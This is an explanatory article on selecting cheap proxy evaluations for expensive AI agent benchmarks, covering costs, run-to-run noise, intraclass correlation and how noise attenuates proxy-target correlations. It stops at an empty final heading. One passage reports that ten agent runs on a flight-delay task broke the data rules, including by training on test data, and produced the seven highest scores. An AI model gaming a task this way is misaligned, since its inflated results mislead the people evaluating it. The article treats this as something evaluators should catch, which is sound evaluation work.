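# Choosing cheap proxy evaluations for costly AI capabilities when repeated runs disagree

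## What a proxy evaluation is and when one is needed

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. It consists of a set of tasks, a way of presenting them to the model and a rule for scoring the results. AI developers run these tests to compare models and to decide what precautions a new model needs before release. Outside researchers and customers run them to check the developers' claims or to pick a product. When a test is expensive, people look for a cheaper one, called a proxy evaluation, whose scores rise and fall with those of the original.

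Many tests of language models consist of short, self-contained questions that a model answers in one reply, often for about a cent each. The expensive tests are mostly of agents, which are language models that work in steps. An agent opens a file or a web page, reads the result, decides what to do next, and continues until it finishes or runs out of budget.

### What an agent benchmark involves

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used agent benchmark, has 500 tasks, each a real bug report from a public software project. The agent gets the report and the project's code, edits the code and submits the change, which then passes or fails automated tests. Anthropic calls the scoring logic a grader and each attempt at a task a trial, and it runs several trials because a model's outputs vary. Some graders are very simple, as in GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants that can browse the web and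 use tools, where each question has one unambiguous answer. The agents listed on the leaderboard page *GAIA Benchmark* are tested on the 165 public questions.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) defines a scaffold as the prompts, tools and control logic that let a language model act as an agent. The leaderboard, hosted at Princeton University, runs many agents under a common setup and provides much of the public data on the cost of agent evaluation.

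The scaffold greatly affects a model's score. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 solved 46% of the tasks in a scaffold called SWE-Agent and none in the leaderboard's own general-purpose scaffold, according to the project's page for the model, *o3 Medium (April 2025)*. The score measures the model and scaffold together, so changing the scaffold changes what the test measures.

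### What one evaluation costs

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts (a rollout is one agent's attempt at one task) across nine models and nine benchmarks. That is less than $2 a rollout, but a benchmark can have hundreds of tasks. The average cost of an evaluation ranged from $13 on ScienceAgentBench to over $450 on Online Mind2Web, where agents navigate websites. The team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

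The money goes on tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill. An agent often gets through hundreds of thousands of them on a single task, and the price per token differed by a factor of more than a hundred between the leaderboard's cheapest and dearest models. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, worked out from the leaderboard's data what one pass through a whole benchmark costs:

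| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research papers) | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| GAIA | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50-task version | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |

The median of $140 is a safer guide to the cost of a GAIA run than the $2,829 figure, which comes from o3 in the general-purpose scaffold. That run scored 28.48%, while o3 in another scaffold scored 32.73% for $136.39. Ndzomga gives the $2,829 before any caching discount, which providers give on text they have already processed. The figure may also be based on an outdated price. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, recomputed the cost of 333 leaderboard runs from token logs. They found that the published cost was right in the median case but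 up to 11.7 times too high in others, and that 16 o3 runs were costed at an old price five times the later one. If the GAIA run is one of those 16, it would cost about $566 at the later price.

Longer tasks cost more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that one pass through MLE-bench, which gives an agent 24 hours on a graphics processor for each of 75 machine-learning competitions, costs about $5,500. One pass through PaperBench, in which agents replicate 20 research papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 with grading. Repeated runs multiply these costs. Running the Princeton exercise eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to roughly $320,000.

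### The basic terms

The *target* is the costly measurement of the capability of interest. A *proxy* is a cheaper measurement that predicts models' scores or ranking on the target. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimates that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified costs $1.19 per task, or $595 for all 500 tasks. Running it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, costs an estimated $0.009 per question. If 100 GPQA questions predicted the SWE-bench score well enough, an evaluator could pay $0.90 instead of $595.

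A *run* is one complete execution of an evaluation on one model, including any random choices made along the way. An agent that solves 23 of 50 tasks on one run scores 46%, but it may solve 20 or 27 on the next. The model's *true score* is the average it would get over infinitely many runs under the same conditions. Evaluators can only estimate it. If three runs give 44%, 50% and 56%, the best estimate is 50%, and a fourth run would probably change that estimate.

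*Variance* measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average. The three scores just given are 6 points below the average, equal to it, and 6 points above it. The squares of those distances are 36, 0 and 36, which add up to 72, and dividing by two gives a variance of 36. We divide by two rather than three because the average came from the same three scores, which makes the distances a little too small. Variance is in squared percentage points, which are hard to picture, so people usually take its square root, the *standard deviation*. Here it is 6 points, which is roughly how far a typical run lands from the average.

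*Correlation* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Suppose three models have target scores of 40, 50 and 60. If they score 70, 75 and 80 on a proxy, the correlation is 1, even though the proxy scores are far higher than the target scores. If they score 75, 70 and 80, the proxy puts the first two models in the wrong order and the correlation drops to 0.5. Researchers who care only about order often replace the scores with ranks before computing the correlation. This is called Spearman's correlation, and here it is also 0.5.

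### Ranking, estimating and checking a threshold

How good a proxy has to be, and in what respect, depends on what the evaluator wants from it. Song and colleagues distinguish predicting a model's score on the target from predicting which of two models is stronger on it.

A proxy used for ranking only has to put the models in the right order. The proxy that gave 70, 75 and 80 does this, so it is enough for someone choosing between two products or picking the best of several training snapshots.

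To estimate a score, the evaluator also needs a formula that turns proxy scores into target scores. For those three models, the formula is to double the proxy score and subtract 100. But it may not hold for the next model, even if the proxy still ranks the models correctly. If a new scaffold added 10 points to every model's target score and left the proxy scores unchanged, the ranking would stay right but every estimate would be 10 points too low. Ndzomga found something similar with real agents, using a subset of each benchmark's tasks to predict the score on the full benchmark. On Online Mind2Web, when the test agents used a scaffold that was absent from the fitting data, the rank correlation stayed above 0.90, but the predicted scores were less accurate than guessing the average for every agent.

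A threshold decision depends on whether a model's capability has passed a fixed level, so accuracy matters most near that level. Suppose the threshold is 50% on the target and the proxy's estimates typically miss by 4 points. A model estimated at 70% has almost certainly passed the threshold, but a model estimated at 48% could easily be on either side. A high correlation between proxy and target is little reassurance in the second case, because it may come mostly from very weak and very strong models that were clearly below or above the threshold anyway.

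The two possible mistakes are also not equally serious when the capability is dangerous. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes reports on whether a model has crossed a threshold that poses risks, and a false "no" in such a report could be much worse than a false alarm. Another developer's policy, the *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, calls simple benchmarks "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities" and so sets its cut-offs conservatively. In the example, a cautious evaluator might send every model with an estimate above 42% to the full test, accepting that some of those tests will turn out to have been unnecessary.

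A proxy isn't worthwhile when the target is cheap enough to repeat. Eight runs of ScienceAgentBench cost about $104 at its average price, so it makes more sense to pay for them. Using a proxy also requires some runs of the target, because the evaluator needs both proxy and target scores for a group of *calibration models* to choose the proxy and fit the formula. At PaperBench's price, running 12 models once each would cost $114,000 upfront. That expense makes sense when many more measurements will follow, as when developers test a model repeatedly during training. The Pythia project, which Hugging Face cites, released 2,464 snapshots of its models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives more frequent deployments as the reason for wanting scalable evaluations.

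### Reliability and validity

A bad proxy either gives imprecise measurements or precisely measures the wrong thing. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. It is reliable because its error is always the same, but it is not accurate. A thermometer whose readings vary randomly is useless.

*Reliability* is the consistency of a measurement. It equals the variance of the models' true scores divided by the variance of their observed scores, which include noise. It ranges from 0, when the variation in observed scores is all noise, to 1, when there is no noise. *Validity* is how well a measurement tracks what it is meant to measure. A proxy is valid if models with high true scores on it also have high true scores on the target.

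A long test of science questions could be almost perfectly reliable and still be a poor guide to which models can repair software, if its scores mainly reflect knowledge of chemistry. A proxy can just as easily be relevant but unreliable. For example, an evaluator might use one task from an agent benchmark as a proxy for the whole because it resembles the target so closely, but its score can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another, although the software started from the same state each time. With that much noise, a single run of one task is hardly enough to rank models.

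Stanford AIMS Lab puts reliability first, reasoning that a procedure that gives a different result every time isn't measuring anything about the model. An evaluator choosing a proxy can improve reliability by adding runs or questions, which averages out random noise. But if the proxy tests the wrong thing, more runs only make its result more precise.

### Judging a proxy against a noisy target

An evaluator checks whether a proxy is valid by comparing it with the target, but the target scores are themselves poor measurements. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of a dozen agent configurations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and the best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. With only 48 tasks from the smaller version, Srinivasan and Menzies could not statistically separate 225 of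 the 561 pairs they compared, including one pair whose scores differed by 14.6 points. Some of their uncertainty comes from using a small sample of all possible tasks, and repeating the same 48 would not reduce it.

An invented example, which later sections reuse, illustrates the size of the problem. An evaluator has 12 models, an expensive target and two candidate proxies, A and B. The models' true scores on the target have a variance of 16 squared percentage points (a standard deviation of 4 points). A single model's scores have a variance of 36 from run to run (a standard deviation of 6). A real evaluator would have to estimate both variances from repeated runs.

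One target run then has a reliability of 16/(16 + 36), or about 0.31. The difference between two runs of the same model has a standard deviation of about 8.5 points (the square root of 36 + 36), while the difference between the true scores of two randomly chosen models has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points (the square root of 16 + 16). Rerunning a model therefore typically changes its score by more than the true difference between two models. If the scores are normally distributed, running two randomly chosen models once each will rank them correctly about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

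Suppose the evaluator runs the target once on each of the 12 models and finds that A correlates with the results better than B does. A may be the better proxy, or B may be better and the noise in those 12 runs happened to correlate with A's scores. The noise also tends to pull both correlations towards zero, so even a perfect proxy would probably look mediocre. More target runs would help show which proxy is better, but the evaluator wanted a proxy because target runs are so expensive.

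## Measuring how much scores vary from run to run

In the invented example, the variance is 16 between models and 36 from run to run. To estimate these two variances, an evaluator would run each model several times under the same conditions, then separate the variation between models from the variation between runs of the same model.

### Estimating the two variances

Before measuring variation, the evaluator chooses the model versions, scaffold, prompts, tasks, time limit and sampling settings that the final comparison will use, and keeps them the same in every run. Settings that look minor can change scores a lot, including temperature, which controls how much randomness a model uses in picking each word. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, solved 31.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature zero, in the same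 scaffold. An evaluator who mixed the two settings would mistake this 11-point gap for run-to-run noise.

Evaluators cannot control every condition of a run. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed the versions of the coding agents they tested but reached the models through hosted services, whose operators can change the software or the load at any time. Their estimate of run-to-run variance therefore includes the effects of any changes at those services during testing.

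The evaluator also needs a rule for handling failed runs. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026), agents worked on four scientific tasks with a time limit, and 19.3% of runs in the main experiments ended without an answer. Dropping such runs measures how much the scores of finished answers vary, while scoring them as zero measures how much a user's results would vary. Either rule can be right, but it's better to choose one before seeing the scores, because the two can give very different variances.

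Suppose the evaluator runs each of the 12 models three times and computes the variance of each model's three scores. The average of those 12 variances is the *mean square within models*, which estimates the within-model variance. In this example, it is 36.

The *mean square between models* is the variance of the models' average scores multiplied by the number of runs per model. Suppose the 12 three-run averages have a variance of 28. The mean square between models is then 3 × 28 = 84. If all the models were equally good, it would be about the same as the mean square within models, which is 36, so the gap between the two is evidence that the models differ.

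The variance of 28 overstates how much they differ, because each average still contains some noise. Averaging three runs cuts the noise variance from 36 to 12, so 12 of the 28 is noise and the remaining 16 is the between-model variance. In terms of the mean squares, with K runs per model:

between-model variance = (mean square between − mean square within) / K = (84 − 36) / 3 = 16

Evaluators can easily forget the subtraction. If they used 28 as the between-model variance, they would calculate the reliability of one run as 28/(28 + 36), or 0.44, instead of 0.31.

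Statisticians call this estimate of reliability the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC. ICC(1,1) is the reliability of a single run. The first 1 stands for the simplest design, in which one model's second run has nothing special in common with another model's second run, and the second number is how many runs go into each average. The reliability of a three-run average, ICC(1,3), is 16/(16 + 12), or 0.57. The Spearman–Brown formula gets there directly from the reliability of one run:

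ICC(1,K) = K × ICC(1,1) / (1 + (K − 1) × ICC(1,1))

A reliability of 0.57 means that if the evaluator ran each model three more times, the averages of the new runs would correlate with the old averages at about 0.57. By the same formula, nine runs per model would raise the reliability to 0.80, and about 20 would raise it to 0.90. At PaperBench's price of about $9,500 a run, nine runs of 12 models would cost just over $1 million.

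Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) did this calculation with real models in *Business Arena*. In their test, an agent runs a simulated import-export shop for 30 days, starting with $80,000, and is scored on its final net worth. They ran 15 models ten times each. The typical run-to-run standard deviation was about $39,000, and the standard deviation of the models' true scores was about $50,000. This gives an ICC(1,1) of 0.626 for a single run, which rises to 0.893 for a five-run average and 0.944 for a ten-run average.

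They also checked the result without using the formula. They split each model's ten runs at random into two groups of five, ranked the models on each group, and computed the rank correlation between the two rankings. The correlation averaged 0.898 over 50,000 random splits, close to the 0.893 from the formula. Any evaluator with at least four runs per model can do the same check.

### How uncertain the reliability estimate is

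With 12 models and three runs each, the estimate of 0.57 is very rough. The standard 95% interval starts from F, the ratio of the two mean squares, which here is 84/36, or 2.33. How much F varies by chance depends on how much data went into each mean square, measured in degrees of freedom. The mean square between models has 11 (one fewer than the number of models), and the mean square within models has 24 (two for each model).

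For these degrees of freedom, the F distribution gives cut-offs of 2.59 and 3.17. Dividing 2.33 by 2.59 gives a lower limit for F of 0.90, and multiplying 2.33 by 3.17 gives an upper limit of 7.40. The reliability of the three-run average is 1 − 1/F, so its interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.86. The reliability of a single run is (F − 1)/(F + K − 1), which gives an interval from about −0.03 to 0.68.

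A true reliability can't be negative. The lower end drops below zero because the between-model variance is estimated by subtraction, which gives a negative result whenever the averages vary less than noise alone would predict. It is sensible to read the result as a reliability between 0 and 0.86 for the three-run average. After 36 runs of an expensive test, the evaluator still can't tell whether the averages are nearly all noise or a fairly good guide to the models. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to correct a correlation by dividing by the estimate.

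Having few models limits how much more runs can narrow the interval. For the Business Arena results, the same formula gives an interval of about 0.45 to 0.82 for the reliability of one run, even after 150 runs, because the spread among only 15 models is a poor estimate of the spread among models in general. In the invented example, even unlimited runs of the 12 models would leave an interval of about 0.18 to 0.56 for a single run. This uncertainty matters when the evaluator wants to apply the figure to other models. If only the 12 models are of interest, more runs will eventually give a precise figure.

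The interval also assumes that scores are normally distributed and that the noise is equally large for every model. Bjarnason and colleagues tested the normality of repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified, and 11 of their 12 agent configurations passed, although ten runs can reveal only large departures from normality. Equal noise is harder to defend. In Business Arena, the standard deviation was $18,816 for GPT-5.5 and $66,641 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Averaging such different variances doesn't describe either model well, so an evaluator should check each model's own spread before relying on a single figure.

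### Why costly evaluations are noisy

Most agent benchmarks score each task as a pass or a fail and report the share of passes. If a model has a chance p of passing a task, the variance of its result on that task is p(1 − p). The variance is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half, and it is zero when the model always passes or always fails. For a benchmark of n tasks, the variance of the pass rate from run to run is the sum of p(1 − p) over all tasks, divided by n squared.

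If a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 20 tasks, the sum of p(1 − p) across tasks, where p is the chance of passing, is 5. The variance of the score is then 5/400, or 0.0125, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 11 percentage points. With 500 such tasks, the standard deviation is 2.2 points. Evaluations such as PaperBench tend to have few tasks because each one is expensive.

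The spread of scores depends on the mix of tasks as well as the number. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of solving each of ten of the 20 tasks and a 5% chance of solving each of the other ten. Its average score is still 50%, but the standard deviation falls from 11 points to 4.9 because each result is nearly certain. Developers of hard benchmarks usually want tasks that the best models can sometimes solve, and these tasks contribute the most noise.

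The run-to-run standard deviation of 6 points in the invented example is ordinary by this formula. A 50-task benchmark produces it if the model has about a 76% chance of passing some of the tasks and a 24% chance of passing the rest.

A score varies less from run to run when the agent almost always solves some tasks and almost always fails others. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of the 500 tasks using the R2E-Gym scaffold. If it had a 34.4% chance on every task, its score would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, but Bjarnason and colleagues measured 1.5. In five attempts, the agent would solve about 15.5% of the tasks every time and never solve about 47%.

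The formula is correct only if task results are independent within a run. A network failure halfway through a run could make an agent fail many tasks together, and the score would then vary more between runs than the formula predicts. This is one reason to measure the variance from complete repeated runs and use the formula only as a rough check.

Agents also make many decisions in a row, and a small difference early on can change everything after it. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs word by word and found that they usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one pair, the model Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. Its reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. Then a slight difference in phrasing led one run to search a single file and the other to search a whole directory. The first run put its change in the wrong place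 and failed, while the second solved the task. This happened at temperature zero, where a model should in theory give the same answer every time. In practice, the order of calculations on the hardware varies, which changes the rounding errors and eventually the text.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to be noisier for this reason, but they didn't test this. The effect is limited for tasks scored as pass or fail, because the variance of one task's score can't exceed 0.25 however long the task is. Early differences add noise only if they change whether the agent passes. Scores such as profit have no such limit. In Business Arena, a good purchase in the first week provides money for more purchases later, so small early differences can grow large by the end.

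### What repeated runs have shown

Bjarnason and colleagues have the largest set of repeated runs on a standard agent benchmark, with 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. They tested three models with two scaffolds at two temperatures, and the standard deviation of scores from run to run was between 0.7 and 1.8 points across the 12 configurations. Setting the temperature to zero never reduced the standard deviation, which was larger at zero in four of the six comparisons.

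They then worked out how many runs it takes to tell two agents apart. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about 2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)² runs, where σ is the run-to-run standard deviation and Δ is the true difference. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of runs. With their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a gain of 2 points takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes 36. At 1.8 points, the highest standard deviation they observed, the same gains take 13 and 51 runs.

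In the invented example, two randomly chosen models typically differ by about 5.7 points and the run-to-run standard deviation is 6, so the formula gives 18 runs of each model. At PaperBench's price, comparing two models would cost about $342,000.

Scores with a standard deviation of 1.5 points can still have excellent reliability, because reliability also depends on how far apart the models' scores are. In Bjarnason and colleagues' own minimal scaffold, the three models averaged 16.4%, 31.4% and 63.5% at their recommended temperatures. Those averages imply a single-run ICC above 0.99, so one run is enough to rank the models. In R2E-Gym the ICC was still about 0.95, but two of the models averaged 34.4% and 34.9%, and a single run of each would rank those two correctly only slightly more often than chance.

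The same thing happens in Business Arena. The 0.626 comes from 15 models whose average net worth ranged from $20,856 to $188,488. For the six models ranked fourth to ninth, which averaged between about $89,000 and $126,000, the published means and standard deviations imply a single-run ICC of about 0.07. Picking neighbours from a finished ranking exaggerates the drop a little, but an evaluator who wants to compare the leading models with each other still can't rely on a reliability figure calculated from a mixture of strong and weak ones.

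Wiedmann and colleagues varied how much information the agent got about the task, how it reasoned, whether the prompt asked it to check its work, how much time it had, and which of three sizes of the Qwen model it used. This gave 432 configurations for each task, and they ran each one five times. Of the 18,240 trajectories they released, 8,640 came from this main experiment.

They found that about 54% of the variance came from repeating the same configuration. The figure covers three of the four tasks and only "genuine attempts", meaning runs that beat a trivial answer by a set margin. With all completed runs included, the share rises to about 61%. The ICCs for each task, which are the share of variance due to differences between configurations, were:

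| Task | All completed runs | Genuine attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the redshift of galaxies | 0.333 | 0.362 |
| Astronomy questions | 0.294 | 0.069 |
| Finding promoter regions in DNA | 0.479 | 0.497 |
| Predicting how RNA folds | 0.457 | 0.352 |

Every ICC is below one half. A low ICC can come from noisy runs or from configurations that score nearly the same, so it's worth looking at the variance between runs and the variance between configurations separately. On the astronomy questions, nearly all the agents used the same specialist model and scored close to its accuracy, so the configurations differ little once the failed runs are removed.

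These ICCs don't measure how reliably one run separates the models, because the model was only one of the five things that varied. The amount of information had a larger effect than the model on each of the three tasks where Wiedmann and colleagues compared them. The average difference between the best and worst of the three model sizes gives a rough estimate for the models alone. It was 0.17 run-to-run standard deviations for redshift, 0.70 for promoter regions and 1.25 for RNA folding, which implies single-run ICCs of about 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3. These differences are averages over all the other settings, so the values for any particular configuration could be quite different.

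Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one task, which was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each resulting program on a million flights that the agent never saw. The score is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Among runs that followed the task's rules, the averages of the six pairings spanned 0.0095, while the standard deviation within a typical pairing was 0.0107. These results imply a single-run ICC of about 0.08. By the Spearman–Brown formula, it would take about 43 runs per pairing to reach a reliability of 0.80.

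Averaging three runs per agent was not enough to rank agents reliably. When two agents used the same model, the weaker agent had the higher average in 28% to 44% of the possible comparisons. Switching to a larger model clearly raised the average score over 52 runs of each agent, but when only one run of each was compared, the agent with the smaller model still scored higher 28% of the time.

Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on test data, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Leaving them in would raise the typical standard deviation from 0.0107 to 0.0133. Evaluators should therefore read the logs of runs with unusually high scores before treating those scores as noise or as evidence of ability.

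An ICC below 0.5 means that more than half of the variance in single-run scores is noise. The flight-delay task is clearly below 0.5, and the three science tasks also appear to be, though their estimates are rougher. These cases show that values far below 0.5 occur in practice when the models are close in strength or the test is a single task, so the 0.31 in the invented example is plausible. They don't show how common such low values are, because all four are single tasks rather than benchmarks with many tasks, and three of them compare sizes of the same model. The full Business Arena comparison and both SWE-bench comparisons, which include models of very different strength, have ICCs above 0.5.

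### Reliability across tasks is a different quantity

Some published ICCs for agent benchmarks measure a different quantity. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave models the same questions up to 64 times each, using GAIA and FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. They calculated each model's ICC by dividing the variance between questions by the total variance. Two models with web search had ICCs from 0.304 to 0.774 across GAIA's difficulty levels, and eight models had ICCs from 0.496 to 0.735 on FRAMES.

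A high value here means that the model reliably solves some questions and reliably fails others. This is useful to know if the agent will be part of a larger system that depends on it, which is the use Mustahsan and colleagues have in mind. But the calculation uses only one model at a time, so it can't show whether the benchmark separates one model from another.

The two kinds of ICC can be at opposite extremes. Imagine a benchmark of 500 tasks and three models, which solve any given task with probability 30%, 50% and 70% respectively. No task is easier than any other, so each model's ICC across tasks is zero. Yet each model's score would vary by only about 2 points from run to run, and the models are 20 points apart, so the ICC across models is about 0.99. Now imagine three models that always solve the same 250 tasks and always fail the rest. Each model's ICC across tasks is 1, but the benchmark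 can't distinguish the models.

One run of each model can be enough to rank two models, even when single runs are unreliable on individual questions. On the 26 questions in GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o with web search scored 6.6% and GPT-5 with web search scored 44.2%. The variances for the two models imply that the run-to-run standard deviation of the total score is about 4 points for GPT-4o and about 6 for GPT-5. The 37.6-point gap is five times the standard deviation of the difference between two runs, so one run of each would almost certainly put them in the right order. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude from GPT-4o's accuracy and its ICC across questions of 0.304 that single runs are essentially unreliable. That is fair for any one question, since GPT-4o might pass it on one run and fail it on the next.

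GPT-4o's ICC at that level fell steadily from 0.428 with two attempts per question to 0.304 with 64, probably because the formula for the variance between questions uses the variance of the questions' averages without subtracting the noise left in them. The same omission turned 0.31 into 0.44 in the invented example. With 64 attempts, there is little noise left to subtract, so the final figures are nearly right, but the formula is unsuitable for two or three runs.

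### What repeated runs miss

Repeating a run measures only the variation from things that change between runs, so it misses the effect of anything the evaluator keeps fixed, on purpose or by accident. Anthropic measured an effect of 6 percentage points from the computing resources available to an agent. If a machine has too little memory, for instance, the agent's programs may crash in every run, and ten runs on that machine would give low scores with a small standard deviation.

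Pan and colleagues point out as a limitation that all 150 Business Arena runs took place in the same simulated market, with the same demand and events. The ten-run averages are a reliable guide to how the models perform in that market, but a different market might favor other models. Testing this would require running each model in several markets.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka could check part of this because they also had flight data from 2007, while the agents had worked with flights from 2005 and 2006. On the 2007 flights, the same finished programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting version, and the spread between runs was half as large. More repetitions on the 2006 data would not have shown this. The choice of scaffold can matter even more. Devstral-2, another of the SWE-bench models, averaged 63.5% in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other.

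A hidden condition that lowers every model's score equally leaves the ranking intact, but one that affects only some models can distort it. Suppose six of the 12 models in the invented example ran on strong machines and six on weak ones, regardless of how good the models were. The 6-point effect would raise the between-model variance from 16 to about 26. The estimated reliability of one run would rise from 0.31 to 0.42, even though the ranking had become less accurate. Repeating the runs on the same machines would not expose the mistake. The evaluator would have to rerun some of the models on the other machines.

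## How noise hides a good proxy

In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how much measurement noise lowers a correlation. Several earlier researchers had looked for a link between simple mental tests and ratings of intelligence and failed to find one. According to *Charles Spearman* (Revelle, 2014), he found that correlations between simple tests and complex performance were low more because of poor measurement than because of a weak underlying relationship. A low correlation between a cheap test and a noisy expensive one may have the same explanation.

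Spearman's correction, which builds on this result, was controversial. Spearman (1910) defended it by arguing that a correlation between two variables has little scientific value if it depends on "the mere efficiency with which they happen to have been measured". But the formula for the effect of noise is simple algebra, and an evaluator can use it without applying the correction.

### How noise lowers a correlation

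Each observed score is a true score plus noise. We assume for now that the proxy's noise and the target's noise are unrelated to each other and to the true scores.

The correlation between a proxy and its target is their *covariance* divided by the product of their standard deviations. To compute the covariance, we multiply each model's difference from the average on the proxy by its difference from the average on the target, then average these products over all the models. The covariance is positive if models that are above average on one test tend to be above average on the other.

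With noise, each distance is a true distance plus a noise term, so each product has four parts: true times true, true times noise, noise times true, and noise times noise. The last three average to zero because the noise is unrelated to whatever multiplies it. The covariance of the observed scores therefore equals, on average, the covariance of the true scores.

The variances do grow, because noise spreads the scores out. Reliability is the true variance divided by the observed variance, so the observed standard deviation equals the true one divided by the square root of the reliability. Dividing an unchanged covariance by larger standard deviations gives:

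observed correlation = true correlation × √(proxy reliability × target reliability)

This shrinking is called *attenuation*. In the invented example, proxy B has a true correlation of 0.85 with the target and a reliability of 0.50. Suppose true scores on B and on the target both have a variance of 16, so their covariance is 0.85 × 4 × 4 = 13.6. A reliability of 0.50 means that B's noise variance is also 16, so its observed variance is 32. One target run has a noise variance of 36, so its observed variance is 16 + 36 = 52. The observed correlation is therefore 13.6 / √(32 × 52) ≈ 0.33.

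Proxy A is much more consistent, with a reliability of 0.90, but its true correlation with the target is only 0.60. Its observed correlation is 0.60 × √(0.90 × 0.31), or 0.32. An evaluator who runs each proxy once and the target once would therefore expect correlations of 0.32 for A and 0.33 for B, even though B's true correlation with the target is much higher.

### The ceiling on observed correlations

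A perfect proxy would have a true correlation of 1 and a reliability of 1. Its expected correlation with one target run would be the square root of the target's reliability, √0.31, or 0.55. No proxy can do better on average. An evaluator who accepts only proxies with a correlation above 0.8 would nearly always reject A and B. With 12 models, the evaluator would reject even a perfect proxy roughly 11 times out of 12, and would sometimes accept it only because a correlation calculated from so few models varies a lot by chance.

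Researchers who compare language models with human raters face the same limit, because people's ratings are noisy too. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses the square root of the raters' ICC as a ceiling for models that predict the average human rating, and warns that sampling noise may occasionally push results above it. A correlation slightly above the ceiling therefore doesn't prove that there was a mistake.

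Averaging more target runs raises the ceiling. With four runs per model, the target's reliability is 16/(16 + 9), or 0.64, and the ceiling is 0.8, which only a perfect proxy would be expected to reach.

The proxy's own noise also limits the correlation, and extra target runs don't change that limit. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a personality test with a reliability of 0.40, whose correlation with a perfectly measured outcome can't exceed about 0.63. For one run of B, the limit is √0.50, or about 0.71. Because B's true correlation is 0.85, one run would reach only 0.60 against perfectly measured target scores. A would reach 0.57.

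More target runs would therefore leave A and B looking almost equally good. Target noise lowers both correlations by the same factor, so both proxies look worse than they are and a small difference between them is harder to detect, but on average their order doesn't change. The main thing hiding B's advantage is B's own noise, which the evaluator can reduce by running B several times. Averaging four runs of B raises its reliability to 0.80 and its expected correlation with one target run to 0.42, while averaging four runs of A raises its correlation only from 0.32 to 0.33.

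A second run of the target would also look like a poor proxy. Two single runs have a true correlation of 1, but each has a reliability of 0.31, so they would correlate at only 0.31, slightly below A and B. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves a related result for tasks with several legitimate answers. If the grader accepts only an exact match with one randomly chosen reference answer, the scores from two independent runs of the benchmark correlate at less than 1 across models.

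### What noise does to a fitted line

An evaluator can estimate a target score from a proxy score by fitting a straight line. The slope is the predicted change in the target score for each extra point on the proxy, and it equals the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the proxy scores. Noise in the proxy and noise in the target affect the slope differently.

If B had no noise, the slope would be 13.6/16, or 0.85. Noise doubles B's variance but leaves the covariance unchanged, so the slope falls to 13.6/32, or about 0.43. In general, noise in the proxy multiplies the slope by the proxy's reliability.

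Noise in the target doesn't change the slope on average, because the variance of the target scores isn't in the formula for the slope, but it makes any one estimate less precise. If the 12 observed scores on B have a variance of 32, the standard error of the slope is about 0.17 with noise-free target scores and 0.36 with one target run per model. With the larger error, a slope of 0.43 is hard to distinguish from zero. Target noise also lowers R-squared, the share of the variance in target scores that the line accounts for, from 0.36 to 0.11.

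The smaller slope is right for predicting from a single noisy run of B. If a new model scores 10 points above average on B, about half of that lead is probably noise, so the line predicts a target score about 4.3 points above average. But if the 10-point lead comes from an average of four runs, less of it is noise and the slope should be 0.68. A line fitted to single runs would then predict too small a lead on the target.

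Economists and statisticians call this problem *errors in variables*. In *Breakdown Reliability for Saturated Fixed-Effect Inference*, Halkiewicz (2026) points out that this kind of noise leaves a zero slope at zero, so it doesn't create a relationship where none exists. But it shrinks other slopes towards zero, so their estimated size can be misleading. An ordinary confidence interval is centred on the shrunken slope and doesn't account for the shrinkage. For a study of schooling and wages among twins that relied on self-reported schooling, Halkiewicz calculated that a nominal 95% interval would contain the true slope only 8% to 68% of the time, depending on the assumptions about reporting errors.

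### When a proxy beats direct runs

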